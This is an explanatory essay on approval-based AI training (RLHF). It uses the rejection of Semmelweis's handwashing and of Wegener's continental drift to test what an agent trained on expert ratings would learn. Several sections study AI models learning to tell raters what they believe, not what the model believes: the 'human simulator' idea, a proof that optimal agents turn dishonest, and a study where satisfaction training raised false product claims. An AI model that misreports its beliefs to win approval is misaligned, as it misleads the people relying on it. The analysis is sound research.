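# Overturned expert consensus as a test for AI trained on expert approval

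## What approval training rewards, and how history can test it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers apply it mainly to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because no fixed formula can grade an essay or medical advice, but a person can read two versions and pick the better one. The method depends on raters being able to tell which version is better, but sometimes nobody can, and sometimes nearly every expert in a field confidently picks the wrong one.

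Expert consensus, the position that most recognised experts in a field hold at a given time, has several times gone against claims that later evidence supported. Most obstetricians of the mid-nineteenth century rejected the claim that doctors' unwashed hands were killing women in childbirth. Most geologists of the 1920s and 1930s rejected the idea that continents move. Most gastroenterologists of the early 1980s did not believe that a bacterium causes peptic ulcers. We can use these episodes to examine training on human ratings by supposing that the experts of the day had been the raters and working out what an AI system would have learned to tell them.

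An approval-trained agent is an AI system whose training rewards outputs that its raters approve of. Its overseer is the person or group whose approval supplies the reward.

### How ratings become a reward

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, break the training into three steps. It starts with comparisons: the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. (In some set-ups raters give each answer a score instead.)

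Next, the developers build a stand-in for the raters. Training takes far more judgments than anyone wants to pay people for, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives that cost as the reason for the reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answer people would prefer. It attaches a number $r(y)$ to each answer $y$, and training adjusts these numbers until the gap between two answers matches the split among the raters:

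$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

If 80% of raters prefer $y$, the gap comes to about 1.39. If they split evenly, it is zero.

Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have drifted from the original ones. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model drift further. Without this penalty, according to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the best policy is to give the single top-scored answer every time.

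The truth of an answer appears nowhere in these steps. It affects the reward only so far as it affects the raters.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. He contrasted this with a goal-directed agent, which has a reason to conceal the mistake and resist repair if its designers get its goal slightly wrong. An approval-directed agent has no such reason, because if the overseer would approve of retraining it or redesigning part of it, cooperating is the action with the highest rating.

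The main attraction of the proposal is that the overseer can correct the agent. Christiano also saw a drawback, which is that the agent makes a decision only if it looks good to both agent and overseer, so the weaker of the two sets the limit. A chess program built this way would play moves that its overseer thinks are good.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cite Christiano's proposal as a forerunner of their own training method at Google DeepMind. They admit that their method has much the same drawback, which is that the agent will not learn very good strategies that the overseer cannot understand. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. An agent that depended on human foresight would have had great difficulty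 learning to play it.

The result of a Go game arrives within hours, but in medicine or geology it can take decades. Until then, the overseer corrects the agent and nothing corrects the overseer. If the overseer is wrong, the correction replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Ordinary RLHF is also cruder than Christiano's design, since it rewards answers based on the ratings people gave on the spot rather than those they would give after long thought. Whether longer or better-assisted thought would have kept the experts from being wrong is a separate question.

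### How a belief drops out of the answer

Suppose an agent has read everything available and gives a dissenter a 70% chance of being right. Of the raters, 5% would approve of an answer that sides with the dissenter, and the other 95% would approve of one that sides with the consensus. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is 0.05 for siding with the dissenter and 0.95 for siding with the consensus. Both values would be the same if the agent gave the dissenter a 99% chance. If the agent were instead rewarded for being right, its expected reward at 70% would be 0.70 for siding with the dissenter and 0.30 for siding with the consensus.

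The full training scheme is a little more forgiving, because the tether pulls the model back towards what it would have answered before. Slocum and colleagues derive the optimum for two competing answers. If a share $p$ of the raters prefers answer $y$, the trained model gives $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the original model's probability of giving it. They put the usual choice of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. At 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%.

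In the dissenter's case, a generous assumption is that the untrained model states its belief and sides with the dissenter 70% of the time. By the formula, training at $\beta = 0.1$ reduces this to about once in 2.6 trillion answers, or once in 62 billion if the model started at 99%. No real training run lands exactly on this optimum, so these figures shouldn't be taken literally, but the ratings clearly outweigh the model's belief.

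Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy that controls the variety of answers separately from the tether, and it can bring the answers back in line with the spread of opinion among the raters. In this example, the agent would side with the dissenter about 5% of the time. Its answers would then reflect the panel's minority, but still not the agent's own 70%.

Something similar happens in actual models. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had language models advise shoppers in a simulated marketplace, before and after training for user satisfaction. They varied the information the assistant had about a feature the shopper wanted. When it had none, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before the training and in 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

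The researchers estimated the models' beliefs separately, from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers. The training weakened the link between the models' beliefs and their claims more than it confused them about the facts. This is indirect evidence about panels of scientists, because the models are small and old, and the ratings rewarded pleasing a customer rather than convincing an expert. But it does show that the effect occurs in real models as well as in the mathematics.

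The agent might still express the dissenting belief. It could argue its case, and if a good argument raised approval from 5% to above half, training would reward dissent. Or it could hedge, since raters who would punish "the dissenter is right" may tolerate "the evidence is mixed". How well either approach would have worked depends on how persuadable the panel was, which historians can partly reconstruct from what the experts wrote.

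### Errors that more raters remove, and errors they share

Adding raters works extremely well against some errors, such as one rater misreading a sentence or another being tired, because independent lapses tend to cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority vote of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

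Independence is the weak point, because even voters who cast secret ballots and never speak to each other can make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, concepts and methodology among the usual causes. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in many expert panels, everyone relies on the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, or if the field's concepts rule out the correct interpretation, each additional expert makes the same mistake. In the example above, polling 20 experts gives a rough estimate of the 5%, and polling 10,000 measures it to within half a percentage point but doesn't change it.

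As developers collect more ratings, independent errors average out, but the reward model gets better at predicting the errors that raters share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such dependence costs, using AI judges in place of people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it departed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

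$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. It came to 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 votes and caps a panel of any size at about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a comparable figure for another panel, 3.51 votes from ten judges. People did better in Kohli's estimate, with ten human labels worth roughly four to six votes.

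But Kohli's standard for a correct answer is itself the majority view of a hundred human annotators. If most of them shared an error, it would count as correct, and a judge that avoided it would be marked wrong. Every benchmark whose answer key comes from present-day opinion has this problem. Old disputes are useful because the field has since changed its mind, so researchers can check its earlier judgment against its later one.

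### The historical test

To run the test, pick a year in which the consensus was wrong. Give an imagined agent the evidence available in that year and nothing later. Let a contemporary panel, meaning the experts of the period with the knowledge of their time, rate what it produces. Then ask the agent for

- a verdict: which claim does it call true?
- advice: what action does it recommend?
- an inquiry: which experiment does it propose?

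The later verdict, the judgment of the same field once the decisive evidence is in, supplies the marking scheme.

A verdict alone would not show how likely the agent thinks the dissenter is to be right. An agent that gives the dissenter a 30% chance should side with the consensus if it has to choose. But 30% is more than enough to justify an experiment, or a cheap precaution that the dissenter recommends and that might save lives. The raters may also treat the verdict, the precaution and the experiment differently. An expert who rejects a theory can still approve of a harmless precaution, or of an experiment that the expert expects to refute the theory. In that case the panel would reward the agent for proposing the study that later proves the panel wrong. But the panel could equally well mark the study down as a waste of money.

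The agent's verdict can be wrong for two reasons. The agent may not have known better, either because the evidence of the period favoured the consensus or because the agent misread it. An honest agent would then have made the same mistake, and changing the reward to favour honesty would not have helped. Or the agent may have known better and reported what the panel believed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts the names that Christiano and two co-authors gave to this contrast in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

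*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthful answers, which match the world, from honest answers, which match what the agent itself finds most probable. It proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then every agent capable enough to find the highest-reward policy under all conditions is dishonest and gives the evaluator's answer. Even feedback without mistakes does not guarantee honesty. In the paper's example, an agent learns to spot faulty code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. An agent that predicts faults and an agent that predicts what the engineer would write both get full reward, and they differ only on code too subtle for the engineer to judge.

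The theorems are idealised. No existing system is optimal under every change of conditions, and the proofs assume that agent and overseer describe the world with the same variables, an assumption that tends to fail when a science changes its basic concepts. Still, the theorems give reason to doubt that a cleverer agent would have escaped the problem. It would be better at judging the evidence but also better at predicting the panel's judgments, and it would be rewarded for matching the panel wherever the two conflicted.

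An imagined agent has no beliefs to inspect, so the best substitute is to ask what a careful reader could have concluded at the time, and to try a range of answers. The panel's ratings must also be reconstructed, from reviews, textbooks and meeting minutes. People with strong opinions wrote more of these than others did.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Anyone who reconstructs the evidence of 1850 knows the outcome, and so can easily remember the dissenter's best table but forget the good objections to it, or credit the dissenter with the modern theory instead of the one he or she proposed. The easiest mistake is to set the agent's belief at 70% when a fair reader of the time would have settled on 25%. Researchers can guard against these mistakes by dating each piece of evidence, keeping the objections that the panel had in front of it, and checking what the dissenter claimed. Asking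 a current chatbot to play a physician of 1850 does not avoid the problem, because its training text includes the outcome.

The other main hazard is the choice of cases. These disputes are famous because the dissenter won, so an agent that always sided with the dissenter would get every one right. But if only 5 out of 100 dissenting claims were correct, that agent would be wrong 95 times, and the approval-trained agent that did so badly on the famous cases would be right 95 times. The 5 is only an illustration, since three celebrated cases can't show how often a consensus is overturned. Cases chosen for their outcomes can still show whether rewarding approval would have kept a well-supported claim out of the agent's answers, and how leaving it out would have harmed the people who relied on them.

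## Hand hygiene in Vienna's maternity clinics

Childbed fever, or puerperal fever, is an infection that follows childbirth. Between 1840 and 1846 it killed about one in ten mothers in the First Clinic of the Vienna General Hospital's maternity department, and about one in 28 in the Second Clinic. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor at the First Clinic, concluded that the doctors were carrying the cause on their hands from the dissecting room to the ward. He made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the First Clinic's death rate fell to that of the Second. Most of Europe's leading obstetricians rejected his explanation, although some of them adopted the hand washing.

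### Two clinics and a dissecting room

From about 1840 the First Clinic trained medical students and the Second trained midwives. Which one a woman entered depended mostly on when she arrived. The First Clinic admitted women on four days of the week and the Second on three, with the changeover at four in the afternoon. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, call this almost a randomised trial, and the medical historian Irvine Loudon makes the same point in *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth* (2013). However, according to Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, women dreaded the First Clinic and tried to arrive on the Second's days, and the healthier ones probably managed it more often. On the other hand, in bad months the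 First Clinic moved its sick women to other wards, where their deaths no longer counted in its figures.

The gap was common knowledge, and the authorities had tried to close it. The English doctor C. H. F. Routh visited Vienna and described the attempts in an 1848 paper, which is included in Semmelweis's collected works (*Semmelweis' gesammelte Werke*, 1905). An official commission blamed the large number of students and cut it from forty to thirty, with no effect. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, published an eyewitness report in 1849, which Croft and Kadar (2020) translated as *Prophylactic measures employed at the Vienna General Hospital*. He lists fresh bed linen, whitewashed walls and fumigation. The two clinics also swapped wards at one point, but the First Clinic's death rate stayed high in the Second's rooms.

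The staff of the First Clinic did autopsies, while the midwives practised on leather dummies. Semmelweis saw why this might matter in March 1847, when Jakob Kolletschka, the hospital's professor of forensic medicine, died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. The findings in Kolletschka's body looked like those in the women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis reasoned that particles from corpses had killed them all, carried into Kolletschka's blood by the scalpel and into the women's by the fingers of the doctors who examined them.

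In mid-May 1847 Semmelweis began requiring everyone to wash their hands in chlorinated lime before examining patients. Carl Haller, the hospital's acting deputy director, recorded that Johann Klein, the professor in charge of the First Clinic, had consented.

Stang and colleagues recalculated the death rates from Semmelweis's monthly tables. From July 1840 to October 1846, 2,117 of 18,793 women in the First Clinic died, or 11.3%. From June 1847 to February 1849, 122 of 6,189 died, or 2.0%. The figure of 6,189 is correct, since the monthly births for those 21 months add up to it. The earlier rate is less certain because the annual tables list more women than the monthly ones (4,010 against 3,352 for 1846). Loudon, who uses the annual tables, gets 9.8% for 1840 to 1846, but the fall is very large with either rate.

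The death rate was only 4.9% from November 1846 to March 1847, before chlorine washing began. Semmelweis explained that another doctor, Breit, had held his post in those months, and that Breit and his students had rarely attended autopsies. Semmelweis then returned and spent his mornings dissecting, and 57 of 312 women (18.3%) died in April. His theory explains this very well, though it implicates him in the deaths. But a sceptic could just as easily have cited the same figures as proof that the rate swung wildly on its own.

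### Was it natural variation?

Lynøe and colleagues examine Klein's reply using the figures for 1847. The First Clinic lost 3.04% of its patients in the seven months with handwashing. Semmelweis's 1861 book gives a rate of 5.6% for the five months before, which makes the improvement look modest. But the book lists 912 births for February, while the other months all had about 300. The death rate printed beside it, 1.98%, also fits a number near 300. Lynøe and colleagues conclude that 912 is a misprint for 312 and that the true rate for those five months was 7.8%.

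Wieger's report confirms the correction. It gives 3,375 births for all of 1847, and the monthly figures add up to that total if February had 312.

A two-proportion test measures whether luck alone could produce such a difference. If $d_1$ of $n_1$ women died in one period and $d_2$ of $n_2$ in another, then

$$z = \frac{d_1/n_1 - d_2/n_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(1/n_1+1/n_2\right)}}, \qquad p=\frac{d_1+d_2}{n_1+n_2}$$

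If the underlying risk never changed, $z$ should be between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. The last row of the table compares two periods without handwashing.

| First Clinic, 1847 | Earlier months | Later months | Size of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May against June–December, with the misprint | 120 of 2,134 (5.6%) | 56 of 1,841 (3.0%) | 3.9 |
| The same, corrected | 120 of 1,534 (7.8%) | 56 of 1,841 (3.0%) | 6.2 |
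| January–March against April | 27 of 928 (2.9%) | 57 of 312 (18.3%) | 9.3 |

Chance would produce a gap as large as the first about once in 12,000 tries, and one as large as the second about once in two billion. So even with the misprint, chance is a bad explanation. Nobody in Vienna could have run this calculation at the time, because such tests came into use only in the early twentieth century.

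The lower figure probably did not strengthen Klein's scepticism, although Lynøe and colleagues think it did. It is a misprint in a book from 1861. The correct yearly total was in print by 1849, and Klein ran the clinic and had its records.

The test also fails to answer what Klein probably meant. It treats each death as a separate throw of the dice, whereas physicians of the time thought of childbed fever as an epidemic that came and went. The last row of the table gives them some support: the rate jumped between March and April by far more than luck allows, and the washing had nothing to do with it. There had been long lulls too. From March to September 1841 the First Clinic recorded 51 deaths among 1,612 women, or 3.2%, which is nearly as good as the first seven months of washing. (That lull was partly an artefact. Semmelweis estimated that the clinic had moved 60 to 80 sick women elsewhere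 in May 1841 alone.)

At the end of 1847, natural variation was a reasonable explanation for the fall in deaths, but a year later it was much weaker. In 1848, 45 of the 3,556 women in the First Clinic died, or 1.3%, whereas the annual rate had never been below 6.9% from 1841 to 1846, the last six full years before the washing began. A sceptic could still have noted that the Second Clinic's rate had roughly halved between 1846 and 1848, from 2.8% to 1.3%, without any washing there, so something else had probably improved as well. But if the First Clinic's rate had also only halved, it would have been about 5.5%. Haller's report on 1848 listed ten years of figures for both clinics side by side, so its readers could have made this comparison themselves.

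### The objections

Most obstetricians first saw the evidence in a two-page notice that Ferdinand von Hebra, a colleague and supporter, published in December 1847, rather than in Haller's table. Hebra compared April and May, with more than 18 deaths per 100 births, to the period since, with 2.45. He had picked the two worst months of that year as his baseline, and the second figure is wrong. He reports 47 deaths in 1,547 births, which is 3.04 per 100. Hebra asked the heads of maternity hospitals to confirm or refute the finding. Approving letters came from Kiel and Amsterdam, but there was little public response, and a French journal ran the story under the heading "Dubious Anecdotes".

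Carl Levy, professor of obstetrics in Copenhagen, replied that the figures were a fluctuation and that the trace of matter under a doctor's fingernail was too small to kill anyone. His objection about quantity was sensible if the matter was a poison, since a poison's effect depends on the dose, and nobody in the debate knew that the matter was alive and would multiply. Still, Kolletschka had died from a cut, and every physician knew that a speck of cowpox was enough for a vaccination. These cases showed that a small amount of matter could have a large effect, and Levy had no good reason to rule that out here.

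Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, argue that the main objection was logical, and that Klein shared it. Deaths fell after the washing began, but that doesn't prove that the washing caused the fall. The editors of the *Gazette médicale de Paris* made this argument in 1850 when reviewing Wieger's report, and reminded readers of the "singular and capricious fluctuations of epidemics". They were right that a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, but much less convincing about the difference between the clinics. They wrote that midwives handled some corpses too, and doubted that a mere difference in the number of autopsies could explain so enormous a difference in deaths. They didn't explain why an epidemic would keep to one clinic for years and follow that clinic when it changed wards.

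Semmelweis responded to the logical objection by experimenting on rabbits. He and a colleague introduced infected matter into nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven developed changes like those in the dead women. The physiologist Ernst Brücke ran a second series in 1850, but the results were ambiguous, and he recommended continuing the trial in the clinic instead. Wieger, who was completely convinced of the theory, had failed to infect any rabbits.

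Physicians also objected to Semmelweis's claim that childbed fever had a single cause. At the time, they defined a disease by its symptoms or by the damage it left in the body, and expected it to have many causes. Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as Klein's assistant, listed thirty for childbed fever, with infection from corpses at number 28. Semmelweis instead defined childbed fever as the fever that comes from absorbing decaying animal matter. *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) describes how close to nonsense this seemed to his contemporaries. Their complaint was fair, because a critic could hardly produce a counterexample when any fever with another cause was, by definition, not childbed fever. Semmelweis also had the cause slightly wrong, since bacteria cause the disease and decaying matter is only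 one of the things that carry them.

But this objection came too late to explain the early resistance. According to Carter's *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory* (1985), Semmelweis seems to have first claimed a single cause in a lecture in May 1850. His supporters also blamed sources other than corpses from the start, contrary to a common assumption. Hebra's notice already traced further cases that autumn to two women, one with a festering cancer of the womb and the other with an infected leg. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki argues in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for, which would make the rejection of his views less puzzling. According to Kadar and Croft, she argues partly that he had already announced a sole cause twice and been wrong. They reply that he never published any such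 earlier versions.

Some of the resistance had little to do with evidence. Anyone who accepted the theory had to accept that doctors had killed thousands of their patients, and that midwives had been safer. Klein was also in conflict with younger faculty members, who used Semmelweis's success against him. A low rating has the same effect on an agent that learns from approval, whichever of these motives lies behind it.

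### Doctors who washed without believing

British doctors had the least trouble with Semmelweis's idea, partly because they mistook his results for support of what they already believed. Alexander Gordon of Aberdeen had suspected in 1795 that birth attendants spread the fever, as did Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston in 1843. When Routh's paper on Vienna came before a London medical society in 1848, speakers already knew that a doctor who had attended one case could pass the fever on with his hands, according to the *Lancet* report quoted in Sinclair's *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909). The Edinburgh professor James Simpson took Semmelweis's view for the ordinary British one, but Semmelweis protested that he traced the fever to decaying matter of any origin, not only to earlier cases. An English-language notice of 1852, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, also presents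 the Vienna figures as overwhelming proof that attendants carry the disease between patients.

Lynøe and colleagues write that many clinicians on the Continent adopted the washing while rejecting the theory. The best-documented example is Vienna itself. Jadraque and Carter found from the monthly figures that under Braun, from April 1849 to the end of 1853, the First Clinic had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. At the 1846 rate it would have had about 2,200 more. Braun said that he enforced the washing strictly, even in the Second Clinic, and the figures are consistent with this. He barred students from examining women on a day when they had touched a corpse. In an 1857 textbook he doubted that corpses were a prominent cause, but still called it "the height of irresponsibility" to examine a woman with hands that smelled of them. Jadraque and Carter's findings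 contradict the popular story that the washing stopped when Semmelweis left and women started dying again. *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on* (Noakes et al., 2008) still connects a rise in deaths with the end of handwashing after his departure.

In 1854, after Braun had left the post, the First Clinic's rate rose to 9.1%. Lynøe and colleagues suspect half-hearted washing, but the Second Clinic's rate also rose that year, to 6.2%, so the cause may have been something that affected both.

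Chlorine handwashing spread less outside Vienna than the Viennese example suggests. According to Sinclair, Levy told Semmelweis in 1858 that his staff in Copenhagen took no precautions beyond ordinary cleanliness and hardly ever used chlorine, though they avoided examining women in labour on the same day as an autopsy. Loudon thinks Semmelweis had very little effect on obstetric practice anywhere.

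### What an approval-trained agent would have learned

The test asks for a verdict, advice and an inquiry, and here the contemporary panel would have treated them quite differently.

A panel of Continental experts would have trained the agent to reject Semmelweis's doctrine. Jadraque and Carter find that everyone who responded to him up to 1860 either rejected his central claim or misunderstood it. The closest thing to a vote was a debate among German physicians at a congress in Speyer in 1861. The editor of the collected works names seven speakers, and only one, Lange of Heidelberg, sided with Semmelweis. The speakers were not a random sample of physicians, but if one rater in seven prefers an answer and the untrained model is evenly split, then under the formula for the trained optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives that answer about once in 60 million times. Given the same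 evidence, a London panel would have rewarded the agent for saying that doctors' hands carry the disease.

The ratings might not have matched what the raters thought. Joseph Späth, a Vienna professor whom Semmelweis had counted among his main opponents, had come to agree with him by 1864 and remarked that nearly all obstetricians now did too, though few admitted it. This is one man's impression, but if he was right, the agent would have learned only the opinion that experts were willing to express publicly.

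An honest agent would not have been certain either. In December 1847, with only Hebra's notice as evidence, it could reasonably have put the chance that the washing worked below 50%. By 1849, with Haller's table, it should have put that chance well above 50%, but considered it much less likely that decaying matter was the only cause. Its verdict is a little tricky to grade because the field later accepted that hands carry the infection but replaced decaying matter with bacteria as the cause.

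The advice was much easier to justify. Suppose that at the end of 1847 the agent gave the washing only a 10% chance of having caused the fall in mortality from 7.8% to 3.0%. With about 3,400 births a year, a real effect of that size would save some 160 women annually, so the expected benefit was 16 lives a year. The drawbacks were sore hands and the expense of some chlorinated lime. Braun made much the same choice when he kept the washing despite thinking corpses a minor cause, and Klein had also consented to it. The agent could have earned approval for recommending chlorine if it presented the washing as one sensible precaution among several.

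This holds only for advice given after someone had tried chlorine handwashing. In 1846 the experts recommended fewer students, clean linen and fumigation, and an agent trained on their approval would have recommended the same. Semmelweis thought of chlorine because of a theory that his colleagues later rejected.

The theory also affected how thoroughly people washed. At first Semmelweis required them to wash with chlorine only when they entered the ward. In October 1847 the doctors examined a woman with cancer of the womb and then twelve others, eleven of whom fell ill. He concluded that living patients could be a source too, and ordered washing between examinations. Someone who thought washing protected only against material from corpses would have had no reason to wash between patients. Wieger noticed that some students washed carelessly or resentfully until they became convinced that it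 worked, after which they policed each other. An agent that recommended washing but played down the reason would probably have saved fewer women than one free to explain it.

In 1848 Josef Skoda, a professor of medicine in Vienna who supported Semmelweis, proposed that the faculty appoint a commission to examine Semmelweis's results. The review was to cover women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital. They fell ill less often than women who gave birth in the First Clinic, and Semmelweis's explanation was that students had not examined them during labour. This was a good test because it needed no new patients and could have produced evidence against his explanation. The faculty adopted the proposal but did not elect Klein to the commission. Klein protested, the ministry intervened, and the commission never began its work. Semmelweis lost his post in March 1849 and was later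 refused access to the figures on street births.

So a majority of the faculty would have rewarded an agent for proposing the study, even though most of the profession rejected the theory behind it. Jadraque and Carter suspect that the younger professors mainly wanted to embarrass Klein, noting that Skoda never mentioned Semmelweis again in his lectures or published work after Semmelweis left Vienna. With Klein as its only overseer, the agent would have learned not to propose the commission. But Klein had allowed the handwashing, which was also an experiment. He seems to have objected to other people investigating his clinic, so the agent might still have earned his approval by proposing a study he could run himself.

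Without the commission, the question stayed open for decades. Leading Austrian obstetricians were still arguing about the cause in the mid-1870s, according to *Antiseptics leave the Clinic*. Antiseptic methods became routine in obstetrics only in the 1880s. They came from surgery, where Joseph Lister, influenced by Louis Pasteur's work on microbes, had introduced them. Lister did not hear of Semmelweis until long after his own method was established.

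## Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved thousands of kilometres apart. He published a book on the idea in 1915 and revised it three times before he died in 1930. The continents do move, but most geologists, especially in North America, did not accept this until the 1960s. The case is harder to judge than Semmelweis's because Wegener was right about the movement but badly wrong about its causes and speed. His critics could refute much of what he wrote and still be wrong about whether the continents move.

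### Wegener's evidence

The coasts of South America and Africa look as if they would fit together. People noticed this long before Wegener. *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (Pellegrini, 2019) recounts that the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and flood had torn America away from Europe and Africa. Wegener added a great deal of evidence that other features also matched across the gap. He compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper whose lines of print run on from one piece to the next.

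The best evidence from rocks came from the South African geologist Alexander du Toit, who spent five months in South America and published a comparison of its geology with South Africa's in 1927. The folded mountains of the Cape have a counterpart near Bahía Blanca in Argentina, with similar layers in the same order. Both continents also have shales containing *Mesosaurus*, a reptile unknown anywhere else. Charles Schuchert, a Yale palaeontologist who opposed drift, counted 51 such similarities in du Toit's book. *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (Krill, 2011), a history written firmly on Wegener's side, reprints parts of Schuchert's review. Schuchert conceded that quite a number of the similarities were real, but said that palaeogeographers had long since explained them.

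Wegener also had evidence from past climates. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets left deposits in South America, Africa, India, Australia and Antarctica, including places that are now in the tropics. If these lands lay together near the South Pole, one ice cap could have covered them all.

Opponents explained the matching fossils with land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener replied that this contradicted isostasy, the finding that the Earth's crust floats on denser material. A bridge of light continental rock could not sink into the heavier rock of the ocean floor. Isostasy also made drift easier to imagine. Scandinavia has been rising since its ice sheet melted, so the material underneath must be able to flow, and the crust might also move sideways.

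### His errors

Wegener suggested that a weak force from the Earth's rotation pushed continents away from the poles, and that tidal forces dragged them westward. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed with a few calculations that these forces were far too small. Wegener also thought that continents ploughed through the ocean floor, but they ride on plates that include ocean floor. He was more tentative about causes than about the rest of his theory, according to *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s*.

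Wegener also believed that longitude measurements already showed Greenland moving. According to the University of Saskatchewan's *Alfred Wegener's Arguments for Plate Tectonics*, he calculated that Greenland and Scandinavia were separating by 11 metres a year, though he admitted that the measurements were inaccurate. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (1939) quotes Professor Nørlund, head of the Danish Geodetic Survey, who gave Wegener's figure as about 20 metres a year. The modern figure is about 2.5 centimetres, so Wegener's rate was too high by a factor of about 440 or 800, depending on the source.

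For a while the measurements seemed to support Wegener. In 1932 Jelstrup measured the longitude of Sabine Island, off eastern Greenland, and found it 615 metres west of its position in 1870, or about 10 metres a year. *Wegener Theory*, a newspaper article, said this proved the movement "indubitably". But the older observations had a systematic error of at least 83 metres, and at the modern rate Greenland would have moved about 1.5 metres in those 62 years. The Danish survey measured another site in 1927 and 1936, using a first-class instrument on the same pillar both times, and got practically the same result. This ruled out Wegener's rate but not drift itself, since at the modern rate Greenland would have moved only 22 centimetres in those nine years.

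### Was the missing mechanism the reason?

The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists rejected continental drift because the theory conflicted with the way they thought science should work. In *Continental Drift*, she describes the usual explanation, that nobody knew what could move a continent, as false. *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) presents her argument at greater length.

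She gives three reasons. The first is that American geologists valued the "method of multiple working hypotheses", in which they gathered observations and weighed several explanations against them. Wegener seemed to have started with his answer and then looked for support. In a 1922 review quoted in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, the American geologist H. F. Reid objected that science proceeds by induction, "not by first guessing at the cause".

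The second reason was isostasy, which had two versions. Mountains stand high because their rock is less dense in one version, and because their crust is thicker in the other. American surveyors had used the density version to predict gravity across the United States very precisely. But drifting continents would thicken the crust by squeezing it, which fits the thickness version. The third reason was that geologists inferred past climates from fossils by assuming that the Earth had worked then much as it does now. If the continents had been in different places, those inferences would be in doubt.

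Oreskes is right that a missing mechanism can't be the whole explanation, because the same geologists accepted other large movements without one. The structure of the Alps shows that great sheets of rock slid over one another for many kilometres. In a 1929 textbook, Chester Longwell of Yale, one of Wegener's critics, put the shortening of the crust there at well over 100 miles and called its cause "one of the great mysteries of science". Bailey Willis of Stanford, another critic, reprinted a Swiss geologist's argument that the facts in the Alps forced geologists to accept the movement and wait for an explanation. Longwell and Willis could have said the same about continents, but they could also have answered that a geologist can trace the displaced rocks in the Alps on foot, whereas the case for drift was circumstantial.

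Still, the mechanism mattered to them. Longwell also objected that geophysicists knew of only tiny horizontal forces on continents. Schuchert quoted a passage in which Reginald Daly of Harvard, the leading American supporter of drift, said that Wegener had not found the force responsible. Krill points out that Schuchert ended the quotation just before Daly proposed his own force, gravity pulling the continents downhill. The philosophers Weber and Šešelja, whom Pellegrini quotes but disagrees with, think the main trouble was that accepted physics made Wegener's version of drift implausible. This is a better objection than the textbook one that Wegener had no mechanism, because he did propose one, but it was wrong.

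The British geologist Arthur Holmes had a much better explanation of how continents could move. He calculated that radioactivity produced more heat inside the Earth than the rocks could lose by conduction. Hot material would therefore rise, spread sideways and sink again, carrying continents along at about 5 centimetres a year. In 1927 he offered a paper on this to the *American Journal of Science*, but Schuchert, an editor there, declined it. Holmes read the paper in Scotland in January 1928, and a Glasgow society published it in full three years later.

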